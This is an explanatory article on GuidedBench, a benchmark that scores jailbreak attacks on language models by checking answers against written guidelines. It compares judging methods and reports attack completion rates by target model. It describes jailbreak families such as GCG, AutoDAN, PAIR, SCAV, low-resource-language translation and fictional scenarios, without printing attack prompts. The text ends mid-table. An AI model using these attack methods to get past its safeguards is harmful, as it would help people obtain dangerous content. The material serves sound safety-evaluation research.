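# GuidedBench: scoring jailbreak attacks against a written guideline for each question

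## What is GuidedBench, and why do jailbreak success rates disagree?

GuidedBench is a benchmark for jailbreak attacks on large language models. A jailbreak is an input or intervention that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, such as a request for help with fraud. The benchmark has 200 harmful questions, each with a written guideline listing the points a successful answer must contain. Its scoring system, GuidedEval, measures the share of those points that appear in the model's answers. Huang, Wang and colleagues found in *GuidedBench* (2025) that attacks with published success rates above 90% score at most about 30% on this measure.

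Ruixuan Huang, Xunguang Wang, Zongjie Li, Daoyuan Wu and Shuai Wang posted the first version of GuidedBench on 24 February 2025, with the subtitle *Equipping Jailbreak Evaluation with Guidelines*. In it, they gave their affiliation as the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They surveyed 35 jailbreak papers and tested eight attacks. For the version published in 2026 by ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, they surveyed 37 papers and tested ten attacks (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They also changed the subtitle to *Measuring and Mitigating the Evaluation Discrepancies of In-the-wild LLM Jailbreak Methods*. The discrepancies are disagreements between published success rates, which the benchmark is meant to solve.

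### How a success rate comes about

To measure an attack, a researcher takes a set of harmful requests, applies the attack to each, and collects the answers of the model under attack, the target model. A judge then decides for every answer whether the attack succeeded. The judge may be a few lines of code or another language model. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of requests on which the judge counts a success:

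ASR = (1/N) × [J(q₁, y₁) + J(q₂, y₂) + … + J(q_N, y_N)]

Here N is the number of requests, qᵢ is a request, yᵢ is the target model's answer to it, and J is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The arithmetic is simple, and nearly all the difficulty is in judging whether an answer is a success. An ASR of 80% may mean in one paper that the model stopped apologizing and in another that it gave a usable plan.

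### The judges in use before GuidedBench

Keyword matching is the way of judging that takes the least compute. Negative keyword matching looks for phrases of refusal and counts the attack as a success if the answer contains none of them. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on an evolutionary attack of the same name, gives "I am sorry" and "As a responsible AI" as typical phrases. Positive keyword matching looks for phrases of agreement, such as "Sure", and counts a success when it finds one. Neither version checks whether the answer is relevant to the question. Liu and colleagues had noticed that a model sometimes goes off topic instead of refusing, so they added a second metric in which a GPT model rechecks each answer.

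An answer that isn't a refusal can still be useless to an attacker. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that only translated requests into Scots Gaelic. Most of the answers they got were incoherent or lacked substance.

HarmBench, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviors, uses a language model as the judge. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to judge, yes or no, whether an answer exhibits the requested behavior. A clear attempt is enough for a yes. For example, a malicious program counts even if it does not work, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure whether a model's safeguards held, separately from its programming skill.

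PAIR is an attack that uses one language model to jailbreak another. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a jailbreak. (GuidedBench uses a community reproduction of the rating prompt, with a scale of 0 to 10.) For the main results in their 2024 revision, they chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, because it counted only 7% of the failed attacks in their test set as jailbreaks. It also missed 47% of the real jailbreaks.

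StrongREJECT, the benchmark of Souly and colleagues, splits the verdict into parts. A language model first decides whether the answer is a refusal. It then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2)/8

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 puts the sum of the two ratings, which runs from 2 to 10, onto a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that does not refuse and gets a 4 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness therefore scores 5/8, or 0.625. A refusal scores 0 whatever its ratings. So does an answer that avoids refusing but gets the lowest mark on both ratings, and this is the whole point of the design: babble earns no more than a refusal does.

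Souly and colleagues also compared these judges with human raters. They used 17 jailbreak methods on four target models, had five paid labelers rate the answers, and took the median rating for each of 1,361 request-answer pairs. The table shows how far each judge scored above the humans on average, on a scale of 0 to 1. It also shows the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking of the attacks and the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is a complete reversal.

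| Judge | Average excess over human score | Agreement with human ranking of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Negative keyword matching | 0.484 | −0.394 |
| PAIR rating | 0.152 | 0.249 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, with rating instructions | 0.012 | 0.846 |

Keyword matching gave scores that were too high by nearly half the scale, and if anything it ranked the attacks in reverse order. Souly and colleagues were testing their own judge on their own questions, which may have favored it. But HarmBench's classifier did almost as well as their judge, so that advantage probably doesn't explain why keyword matching did so poorly.

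Chao and colleagues found keyword matching much more accurate. On 100 answers to AdvBench requests, about half of them real jailbreaks, the keyword rule agreed with the majority of three experts 80% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4. It counted 23% of the failed attacks as successes. The two studies probably disagree because their attacks failed in different ways. The keyword rule looks for refusal phrases, so it works tolerably well when a failed attack ends in a plain refusal, but badly when the attack confuses the model into writing something irrelevant. If that is right, keyword matching inflates the success rates of some attacks more than others, which is worse for comparing attacks than an error that raises every rate by the same amount.

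Judges also define success differently, so their success rates would disagree even if every judge were accurate. HarmBench's judge counts a serious but useless attempt as a success, while StrongREJECT's is supposed to mark it down. Both definitions are reasonable. A developer checking whether safety training held has reason to care about the attempt, while someone estimating how much an attack helps a criminal has to look at what the answer contains. GuidedBench scores what the answer contains.

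### What the published papers used

Huang and colleagues surveyed 37 jailbreak papers since 2022 and recorded which questions and judges each one used. At least 23 took their questions from AdvBench or a subset of it. AdvBench is the question set released with GCG, an optimization-based attack from 2023. It is not a very good set, since Souly and colleagues counted 24 near-identical requests among its 520. At least 16 of the 37 papers checked for refusal keywords, often alongside a second judge. That is a little under half, though Huang and colleagues say "most papers" at one point. The papers that used a language model as judge chose different models, including Vicuna-13B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. Huang and colleagues suspect that the old setup survives because newcomers need results they can compare with earlier ones.

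The numbers are not comparable even then. For example, Huang and colleagues write in the first version of the GuidedBench paper that GCG has a success rate of 57.0% against Llama-2-7B-Chat in the GCG paper and 45.4% in the AutoDAN paper, although both papers used the same questions, target model and judging method.

The example is not quite right. The 57.0% figure from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced GCG, is the rate at which the attack made the model produce an exact string of text, which is a different task from getting it to comply with a request. The figure for harmful requests is 56.0%. It comes from the first 100 requests, and an answer passed if it was a reasonable attempt to comply, with a human deciding where necessary. Liu and colleagues ran GCG on all 520 requests, for 1,000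 steps where Zou and colleagues had used 500. They got 45.38% when judging by refusal keywords and 43.08% with the GPT recheck. At least three differences in method might account for the gap of between ten and eleven points between 56.0% and 45.38%. The corrected example is arguably better evidence than the original, since even the people surveying the field took the two setups to be the same.

Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine distinct evaluation setups in earlier work. They also found that the permitted length of the target model's answer could by itself change a keyword-based ASR by up to 30%, presumably because a longer answer is more likely to contain a listed phrase. They fixed the length at 512 tokens (word fragments), while Chao and colleagues used 150. The choice of questions can matter even more. In the paper by Chao and colleagues, GCG succeeds against Llama-2 on 54% of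 a 50-request subset of AdvBench and on 2% of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a later question set. The query counts listed beside the two figures also differ widely, so the questions may not be the only thing that changed.

### The same problem in October 2026

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that the choice of judge still decides the result, even now that better judges are available. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 AdvBench requests each, and judged the outcome in three ways: by refusal keywords, with a fine-tuned classifier, and with Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's scoring instructions.

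The scoring methods disagreed most about attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Hmong. Over the 150 combinations of request and model, keyword matching counted 144 successes (96.0%), the classifier counted 94 (62.7%), and the judge with StrongREJECT's instructions counted 4 (2.7%). This family of attacks ranked first of the eight by keywords and last by StrongREJECT's criteria. Nguyen and colleagues found the reason when they read the 50 final answers that a scoring model had selected for Vicuna. In 31 of them, Vicuna had translated the request back into English without answering it, so the answer contained no refusal phrase for the keyword list to match.

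The three judges differ in more than strictness. DeepInception, an attack built on fictional scenarios, got no successes from the classifier and 56 out of 150 from the StrongREJECT-style judge, which reverses the order of the two. The study has no independent human labels for individual answers, so it shows that the judges disagree but mostly leaves open which is right. Nobody had validated Qwen3-30B as a judge either, and the accuracy that Souly and colleagues measured applies to their own setup. For the translation attacks, though, the 31 echoed requests leave little doubt about which end of the range is closer to the truth.

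Nguyen and colleagues make a second point, which has nothing to do with the quality of the judge. Many attacks get several attempts at each request, and the usual practice is to count the request as a success if any attempt works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), at least one of 90 independent attempts will succeed about 60% of the time, because 0.99^90 is roughly 0.40. The success rate rises even though the attack is no better. Ninety is a realistic number because Chao and colleagues allowed PAIR up to 90 attempts per request, although PAIR's attempts are not independent, since it learns from its failures.

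The formula also applies to a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly passes one failed answer in a hundred, which would be an excellent record by the standards above. If it grades 90 failed answers per request and its errors are independent, an attack that never worked will appear to have a success rate of about 60%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of repetition without any attack. They sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests in its original wording 100 times, at an ordinary sampling setting. Judged by keywords, all 50 requests succeeded at least once. The rate was 80% by the classifier, 50% by the StrongREJECT-style judge, and about 42% by one author's informal reading. With a single attempt per request, all three judges had scored the same model at zero.

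## How does GuidedBench score an answer?

GuidedEval works much like an exam marking scheme. Such a scheme needs questions with fairly definite answers, so Huang and colleagues first rebuilt the question set.

### The 200 questions

GuidedBench starts with 1,823 questions from six existing sets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and narrows them to 200. It rewrites most of those 200, following four principles.

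The target model must refuse the question when it is asked without an attack. Otherwise, the attack would get credit for an answer the model would have given anyway. The question must also be a direct request, without translation, role-play or an invented scenario. These are themselves jailbreak techniques, so a question that contains one would test that technique along with the attack.

The question's intent must be malicious even without a word such as "illegally". Some older questions only add that word to an ordinary question, such as how to open a locked door. A locksmith's usual advice would answer it, and giving that advice is hardly misbehavior. Huang and colleagues checked each question for this problem and tried to avoid those whose answers would also serve a harmless question with little change. Lastly, the question must be specific enough to answer. A question about how to steal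 information, for example, is too broad for anyone to list what a full answer contains unless it says which information.

While writing the guidelines, Huang and colleagues noticed that questions with different aims sometimes needed the same information. They removed a question if others already covered everything it asked for.

Two hundred questions are probably enough for coarse comparisons. Huang and colleagues resampled their results 1,000 times at sample sizes from 10 to 200. At 200, the 95% confidence interval for an attack's score was 6.2 percentage points wide on average, and most of the gain in precision came before 100. They consider this precise enough because the gaps between attacks typically exceed 10 points. That is a bit generous, since adjacent attacks in their ranking of ten are never more than 6.5 points apart, which leaves the order of attacks with similar scores uncertain.

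Of the 200 questions, 180 form the core set, and all the target models refused them. They cover 15 topics, from financial crime (27 questions) and cybersecurity (25) down to crimes against children and general copyright (four each). The other 20 form an additional set, with four questions on each of five topics, and GuidedBench reports its results separately. Huang and colleagues read the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as covering all five topics, but not all of the companies' models refuse them. The table shows which models refused without an attack.

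| Additional topic | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | yes | yes | yes |
| Legal advice | no | yes | yes |
| Financial advice | no | no | yes |
| Political campaigning | no | yes | no |
| Word-for-word copyrighted text | yes | yes | no |

Huang and colleagues score a model only on the topics it refuses. By that rule, medical advice belongs in the core set, since all three vendors' models refused it. But the researchers kept it with legal and financial advice, presumably because the three topics are so similar.

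The core set also depends on which models Huang and colleagues chose. The five target models date from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had planned to include open models from more vendors, but left them out because they were less safe than Llama in early experiments. Another model may answer some of the questions without an attack, so anyone testing one should first send it the questions alone.

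### The guidelines

A guideline has two kinds of scoring point. Entities are specific things a useful answer has to name, such as a material or a tool, and actions are steps it has to explain. (The first version of the paper calls actions "functions".) Each question has at most three entities and three actions, and at least one point in total. The average is 4.3 points per question, so the benchmark has roughly 860. Each point consists of a description and a few examples of content that would satisfy it.

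For the easier questions, Huang and colleagues worked out what an attacker would need to know and wrote the points by hand. For questions they knew too little about, they used language models to produce a draft in two ways. In the first, they showed GPT-4o some handwritten guidelines in a long conversation and asked for new ones in the same style. In the second, they found a "benign twin", a harmless question with the same structure, worked out what a good answer to it contains, and adapted those criteria to the harmful question. Their example replaces instructions for a weapon with a cake recipe, in which the ingredients correspond to entities and the steps to actions.

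Six safety experts then reviewed the guidelines. This is a reasonable safeguard against vague or off-topic points. It is weaker against points that are plausible but unimportant, because an AI safety expert does not necessarily know what a money launderer finds difficult. The benign twin doesn't help much with this either, since it shows how an answer is structured but not which details matter. The risk of including unimportant points is probably greatest for the questions that needed a machine-written draft.

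### From yes and no to a completion rate

For each answer, the judge receives a single prompt containing the question, the answer and all the scoring points. For every point, it must write a reason and then yes or no. It must treat the examples as illustrations only, giving a yes to anything that fits the description and a no if the content does not appear at all. Huang and colleagues argue that this replaces a subjective judgment of harmfulness with a check for whether content is present, which needs only basic reading ability. They used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge for their published scores.

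If a question has k scoring points, the score of an answer y is

S(y) = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k)/k

where mᵢ is 1 if the judge finds point i and 0 if it does not. The completion rate is the average of these scores over N questions:

Completion rate = (1/N) × [S(y₁) + S(y₂) + … + S(y_N)]

This is the ASR formula with a fraction in place of the judge's 1 or 0, so Huang and colleagues call the result a generalized ASR.

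Suppose the request is for a cake recipe and the guideline has two entities and three actions. Answer A is the first half of a recipe. Answer B reminisces about a grandmother's baking and mentions wheat flour. Answer C explains how to freeze a cake.

| Scoring point | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a type of flour | yes | yes | no |
| Names a raising agent | yes | no | no |
| Explains how to mix the batter | yes | no | no |
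| Gives an oven temperature and baking time | no | no | no |
| Explains how to tell when the cake is done | no | no | no |
| Score | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

The completion rate is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or 26.7%. If any hit counted as a success, the success rate for the same three answers would be 66.7%. If success required every point, it would be 0%.

A completion rate of 30% is an average score, not the share of attacks that worked. It could come from an attack that gets complete answers to 30% of the questions and nothing on the rest, or from one that gets 30% of the points on every question. The first attack would be much more useful to a criminal. GuidedBench shows why Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping average scores separate from the share of answers above a threshold.

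### Equal weights

Huang and colleagues weight all the points in a guideline equally so that scores compare linearly, with each point in a five-point guideline adding 0.2. They contrast this with StrongREJECT, whose ratings for specificity and convincingness overlap, so answers that differ in harmfulness can get the same score.

But the same thing happens with equal weights. Any three of the five points in the cake example score 0.6, although a recipe without an oven temperature is much less useful than one without instructions for telling when the cake is done. If every step in a procedure is necessary, an answer with four points out of five may be useless to the person following it. The alternative is to weight the points by importance. JADES, a scoring method described in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026), does this by splitting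 a request into weighted sub-questions. But someone then has to choose the weights, which brings back some of the subjective judgment that GuidedBench is meant to remove. Equal weights seem defensible for comparing attacks over many questions, but less so for deciding how dangerous a particular answer is.

The average also depends on the weights. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when a benchmark's categories differ in size, counting every request equally gives a different result from counting every category equally. Huang and colleagues seem to have switched from counting topics equally to counting questions equally. For SCAV, an attack that alters the target model's internal activations, they report an average of 28.2% in the first version and 26.2% in the 2026 version. The topic scores in the first version average to 28.2% if every topic counts equally and 26.2% if every question does.

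### Valid answers that miss the list

A fixed list can penalize an answer for solving the problem in a way nobody foresaw. A flourless chocolate cake, for example, can rise on beaten eggs alone, so a perfect recipe for one might get 0.6 under the guideline above.

Huang and colleagues considered a related objection, that the guidelines might omit details. They reply that a guideline covers the attacker's most important needs and does not have to be exhaustive, and that extra details are hard to quantify and could make the scores less stable. This is a good answer to the complaint that a long, rich response gets no bonus. It is a weaker answer to the flourless cake example, where the response loses points for reaching the goal by another route. How often this happens depends on how broadly they worded the descriptions. A response that used ground almonds would have met the description "names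 the main dry ingredient" but might not have met "names a type of flour".

Cutting answers short can also lower their scores. Huang and colleagues score only the first 512 tokens of each answer, which is a little under 400 English words. They recommend this limit as one of several settings for fair comparison, and it does hold every attack to the same length. But the limit can cut off the last steps of a procedure, which tend to come at the end of the text. Answer A might have been the start of a complete recipe that gave the oven temperature just after the cut.

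The limit probably lowers the scores of some attacks more than others. DeepInception needs the model to tell a story, and Huang and colleagues note that its answers contain a lot of irrelevant material as a result. Such an attack leaves fewer words for the scoring points. The limit is a setting of the experiments, not part of the benchmark, so another researcher could raise it and see how much the scores change.

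### False content can score

The fixed list and the cut can both make scores too low, while ignoring accuracy can make them too high. Huang and colleagues state in the first version that "hallucinations are not evaluated", meaning that the judge checks whether the content is there, not whether it is true. An answer that says to bake the cake at 900 °C for three hours still gets the point for temperature and time.

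Wu and colleagues address this problem with a method called SEAV (Sequential Epistemic and Action-Level Validation), published in September 2026. A language model splits the answer into steps and uses web searches to check whether each one is factually correct and relevant to the request. If the steps form a sequence, the model receives them in shuffled order, works out which must come before which, and compares the result with the order in the answer. Finally, it gives a score from 0 to 1 for whether someone could follow the instructions successfully. A score above 0.25 counts as a jailbreak.

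To test the method on plausible falsehoods, Wu and colleagues used 154 answers that models had deliberately made false instead of refusing. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, StrongREJECT's method counted 95.5% of these answers as jailbreaks. A plain instruction to judge the answer gave 57.8%, and adding a web search lowered this only to 57.1%. SEAV counted 42.2%, which is the best result but still a lot of false answers. Nobody checked that every answer was wrong, so the true error rate may be lower. The result also depends heavily on the judge. With GLM-5 in place of Gemini, SEAV counted only 18.2%.

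Wu and colleagues then applied SEAV to multi-step answers that earlier datasets had labeled as successful jailbreaks. SEAV rejected 26 of 51 from JailbreakBench, 17 of 49 from WildGuardMix and 15 of 68 from GPTFuzz, but none of 77 from JailbreakQR. These rejections are disagreements with the old labels, and no independent expert checked which judgments were correct.

The order of steps matters too. Wu and colleagues rearranged 137 how-to procedures so that at least one step came before something it depended on. SEAV then rejected 61.0% of the procedures it had accepted in their original order, while StrongREJECT's method rejected 1.5% of those it had accepted. They did not test GuidedEval, but its scoring has no rule about order, so an answer with all the right steps in the wrong sequence can get full marks.

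SEAV, in turn, can overlook what is missing from an answer, because it mainly checks the steps that are present. In a follow-up check of 553 answers, Wu and colleagues found that only 60.3% of those in scope were detailed enough to use, and that some vague instructions had passed. A guideline is good at catching such omissions. Checking whether each scoring point the judge finds is true would combine the two approaches, but it would cost more. SEAV takes about eight model calls and five searches per answer, which costs roughly $200 per 1,000 answers, while GuidedEval takes one call.

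Accuracy is also the wrong test for some questions. Nguyen and colleagues observe that help with a harmful activity may need to be accurate to do harm, while harassing text can be harmful in itself. GuidedBench's core set has 14 questions on discrimination and nine on disinformation, where the request is for false content. Wu and colleagues add that for some tasks, such as sexual material involving children or synthesis routes for chemical weapons, a model should refuse, and any other response is a failure even if it is inaccurate. A completion rate of 20% on such a question would understate the failure.

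### Access to the dataset

The guidelines describe what a good answer to a harmful question contains, which makes them more sensitive than the questions alone. Huang and colleagues argue that the material is public or easy to infer, but concede that releasing the detailed examples may carry higher risks. They therefore put the dataset behind a registration page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, where users must log in and say how they plan to use it. They intend it for controlled safety evaluation, red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) and defensive research. The CC BY 4.0 license lets anyone who has the data share it with attribution, so others could get it without registering.

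## How far do the success rates fall, and were the published ones inflated?

Huang and colleagues ran ten attacks against five target models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. On the core set, AutoDAN had the highest average completion rate at 29.45%, followed by SCAV at 26.18% and GPTFuzzer at about 20%. FSJ had the lowest at 0.35%. The target models are old by now, so these figures don't show how well current models resist attacks.

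### Scores by attack and target model

The ten attacks belong to six families. GCG is optimization-based, MultiJail is rule-based, and SCAV works on the model's internal activations. AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and DRA are evolutionary. PAIR and TAP use several language models together, while DeepInception and FSJ rely on demonstrations or fixed scenarios.

The averages of the ten attacks are not all comparable. AutoDAN, SCAV, GCG and FSJ are white-box attacks, which need access to the inside of the target model, so Huang and colleagues ran them only on the two Llama models. The other six are black-box attacks, which only need to send the model text, and their averages cover all five targets. The table shows how much this difference in targets matters, using core-set completion rates from the first version of the paper, which had eight of the ten attacks. The rates are in percent, with every topic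 counting equally.

| Attack | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | – | – | – | 16.8 | 43.6 |
| SCAV | – | – | – | 36.8 | 19.5 |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.3 | 22.5 | 35.2 | 3.5 | 38.7 |
| DRA | 0.0 | 27.7 | 25.9 | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| GCG | – | – | – | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| DeepInception | 0.4 | 18.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| MultiJail | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
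| FSJ | – | – | – | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The four black-box attacks had success rates near zero on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lowers their averages. The white-box attacks were not tested on it. On the two Llama models alone, DeepInception's average would rise from 8.9% to 10.4%, while DRA's would fall from 12.3% to 4.1%, moving it from fourth place to sixth. The top three would stay in the same order.

AutoDAN did much better against Llama 3.1 than against Llama 2, and SCAV did the reverse. Huang and colleagues ask whether many attacks exploit weaknesses of particular models instead of working in general, and they want researchers to report which models an attack works on. PAIR, which they added for the 2026 version, seems to be an exception. The standard deviation of its scores across target models was about a tenth of its average, while for DRA the two were nearly equal. Because PAIR's scores varied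 so little, it presumably had some success against Claude too.

Most attacks scored higher on the 20 additional questions. In the first version, SCAV averaged 46.9% on them, AutoDAN 46.2% and GCG 37.5%. Each topic has four questions, so one question can change a model's topic score by 25 points.

### Changing only the judge

These scores and the published rates above 90% come from different questions, targets, attack settings and judges, so they aren't directly comparable. Even when the target is the same, the cause of a gap can be unclear. GCG's published rate against Llama 2 7B is 56.0% and its GuidedBench score is 8.8%, but those two numbers alone don't show how much of the difference is due to the judge.

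Other studies can also report lower rates than GuidedBench. When Nguyen and colleagues ran AutoDAN against Llama 2 with different questions and settings, it scored 4% by keyword matching and 0% from their StrongREJECT-style judge, compared with 16.8% in GuidedBench.

An appendix table in the 2026 version of the GuidedBench paper allows a much cleaner comparison. It lists scores for the same ten attacks, on the same questions and targets, under four sets of judging instructions. DeepSeek-V3 judged every response, so only the instructions differ. All figures are percentages.

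| Attack | StrongREJECT | HarmBench | PAIR rating | GuidedEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAV | 88.2 | 80.8 | 52.9 | 27.6 |
| AutoDAN | 73.1 | 68.0 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| PAIR | 57.2 | 29.9 | 15.3 | 14.6 |
| DRA | 39.5 | 47.1 | 25.6 | 13.2 |
| TAP | 36.5 | 12.6 | 11.9 | 8.4 |
| GPTFuzzer | 35.9 | 47.7 | 26.1 | 20.0 |
| DeepInception | 35.9 | 24.1 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| GCG | 26.3 | 31.3 | 14.6 | 10.8 |
| MultiJail | 21.3 | 26.0 | 13.0 | 4.8 |
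| FSJ | 10.7 | 36.3 | 21.0 | 0.8 |
| Average | 42 | 40 | 22 | 14 |

(The GuidedEval figures differ from the core-set averages by up to about two points, presumably because the averaging differs.)

The judge's instructions clearly matter a lot, since StrongREJECT's and HarmBench's give about three times the average score of GuidedEval's. SCAV still scores 88.2% on the new questions with StrongREJECT's instructions, so almost all of its fall from the 90% range comes from the judge. The judge explains less of GCG's fall from 56.0%. GCG scores only 31.3% even with HarmBench's instructions, so roughly half of its fall happens before the switch to GuidedEval.

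The StrongREJECT column is probably somewhat too high. Souly and colleagues mention the rescaling of the two ratings only in the text beside their formula, where it is easy to miss. Nguyen and colleagues found that the thesis behind their own paper had left it out of its equation. Huang and colleagues' formula leaves it out as well, and a worked example in their paper shows a specificity score of 0.2. The published rescaling can only produce 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, whereas a rating of 1 divided by 5 is 0.2. This suggests that their code divided the ratings by 5 without first moving the bottom of the scale to zero. In that case, an answer that does not refuse and deserves a score of z gets

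0.2 + 0.8z

and a refusal still gets 0. The error is largest for useless answers, which get 0.2 instead of nothing. It can't explain SCAV's result, because correcting 88.2% would lower it by three points at most. In the worst case, with as few refusals as the scores allow, the correction would lower the average for the ten attacks from 42% to about 29%. That is still twice GuidedEval's average.

### Were the published rates inflated?

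Many of the published success rates were probably inflated, meaning that judges counted failed attacks as successes. The evidence is strongest for keyword matching, a common method in the surveyed papers, which scored attacks far higher than the human raters did. Keyword matching also gave higher scores in Nguyen and colleagues' results, where the average success rate over all attacks and target models was 68.3% by keywords, 26.8% by the StrongREJECT-style judge and 20.0% by the classifier.

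Language models used as judges can make the same mistake. FSJ scores 36.3% under HarmBench's instructions, higher than PAIR or GCG, but only 0.8% under GuidedEval. In the first version of the paper, another language model labeled 320 of FSJ's answers, at least four in five, as garbled or as answering a different question. If those labels are roughly right, most of the 36.3% comes from judging errors.

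The same model flagged such faults in only about 80 of SCAV's answers, so most of them seem to have been on topic. They score low on GuidedEval because they are incomplete. This might be common, because Souly and colleagues found in two experiments that rewriting a request with a jailbreak made models less able to answer it well. An attack can therefore overcome a model's refusal and still get a poor answer.

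Whether an incomplete answer should count as a success depends on the definition. *JailMeter* (2026), a paper on another judging method, agrees with Huang and colleagues that it should not. It counts an attack as successful only if the answer captures the malicious intent and is complete. Its method matched human labels on 97.27% of 330 non-refusal answers. If success requires a complete answer, any published rate that counts incomplete ones is too high.

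A success rate of 90% and a completion rate of 30% measure different things, so the difference between them is generally not a measure of inflation.

Under HarmBench's instructions, 80.8% of SCAV's answers got a yes. If all of SCAV's scoring points came from those answers, each contained about a third of the points for its question on average (27.6/80.8). The 80.8% and 27.6% figures can both be correct, because four answers in five may have been serious attempts to comply, and the typical attempt may have covered a third of what an attacker needs.

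The older kind of measure is still in use. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), published in October, defines the attack success rate as the share of answers under attack that a judge classifies as violating. It also sends each request without the attack to show how much the attack adds. A 90% rate on that benchmark would not contradict a 30% completion rate on GuidedBench, because the two rates measure different things.

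An average completion rate does limit how many answers can score well. If the average is m, at most m/t of the answers can score t or more, because any more would push the average above m. With AutoDAN's average of 29.45%, at most 29.45% of the answers can contain every scoring point, and at most 58.9% can contain half of them or more. A success rate of 90% on the same answers is possible only if an answer with about a third of the points counts as a success. This limit is better evidence of inflation than the gap between 90% and 30% alone, at least for readers who took a published rate to mean that attackers got what they asked for.

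The comparison with human raters somewhat weakens the case that the published rates were inflated. HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's method both came very close to the human average, yet attacks score much higher under their instructions than under GuidedEval's. Perhaps GuidedEval is stricter than those raters were. Or perhaps the two older methods are less accurate on Huang and colleagues' attacks, or with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, since Souly and colleagues tested them with other models. The four-judge table has no human scores, so it can't show which explanation is right.

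Scores also rise when the questions are more explicit about what they want, so the low scores partly reflect what was asked.

Huang and colleagues write that earlier judges also underrated some attacks, and they name DeepInception and MultiJail, whose answers contain a lot of irrelevant text. The averages don't support this, since GuidedEval scores each of the ten attacks lower than the other three judges do. But the claim can hold for single answers. In one of their examples, a target model replied sarcastically and still gave two of the five scoring points, which earns 0.4 from GuidedEval. The other three judges rated the reply harmless. A few answers like this make little difference to an average if the older judges overrate many others. For DeepInception, the PAIR rating and GuidedEval are only 0.6 percentage points apart, so the two kinds of error may nearly cancel out. StrongREJECT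 gives the same attack 35.9% against GuidedEval's 10.2%, so the answers it overrates must far outweigh any it underrates.

### Which topics look most vulnerable

The topic scores in the 2026 version are easy to misread as completion rates. For the eight attacks that appear in both versions, each later score is the earlier one multiplied by the number of questions in the topic and divided by 12, the average number of questions per topic (180/15). This makes the plain average of the 15 topic scores equal to the average over all 180 questions, which may be why Huang and colleagues scaled them. But a topic with 36 questions and a completion rate of 50% would score 150%.

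The table shows the effect on SCAV's scores for six of the topics, in percent.

| Topic | Questions | Completion rate, first version | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| General copyright | 4 | 42.5 | 14.2 |
| Disinformation | 9 | 37.0 | 27.8 |
| Harm to people | 20 | 33.3 | 55.4 |
| Financial crime | 27 | 22.4 | 50.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 25 | 20.1 | 41.9 |
| Terrorism | 6 | 13.3 | 6.7 |

Scaling makes the large topics look the most vulnerable. Financial crime appears to be one of SCAV's best topics, although its completion rate there is below its overall average. Without the scaling, copyright comes first in the average over the eight attacks, with 21.0%, and disinformation second, with 17.5%. Financial crime is ninth of the 15 topics, with 13.7%, and terrorism is last, with 8.2%. (The later table lists 10 discrimination questions, but the overall averages fit the earlier count of 14.)

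In the first version of the paper, Huang and colleagues call pornography and terrorism "almost immune" to jailbreaks, and suggest that strict laws may have affected the training data. "Almost immune" is too strong even on the unscaled figures. AutoDAN scored 31.4% on terrorism, slightly above its average, and SCAV scored 30.8% on pornography, also above its average. The exact order of the small topics is also uncertain, because there are only six questions on terrorism and four on copyright.

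## Does a guideline make the judge more reliable?

GuidedEval gives lower scores than the older judges, but lower scores are not necessarily more accurate. To test whether they are, Huang and colleagues began with answers that had clearly failed.

### Failed answers that look like successes

Huang and colleagues picked out five kinds of failed answer that might fool a judge. For each kind, they calculated a false-positive rate, which is supposed to show how often a judge counts such answers as successes. All figures are percentages.

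| Kind of failed answer | Negative keywords | Positive keywords | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | PAIR rating | GuidedEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to help, then refuses | 7.69 | 84.62 | 30.77 | 21.54 | 16.92 | 5.64 |
| Gives only general advice | 35.76 | 61.59 | 13.25 | 24.64 | 10.13 | 9.07 |
| Rewords the question | 87.63 | 33.68 | 63.57 | 16.53 | 16.53 | 5.23 |
| Garbled text | 74.15 | 44.66 | 36.32 | 11.41 | 15.15 | 3.64 |
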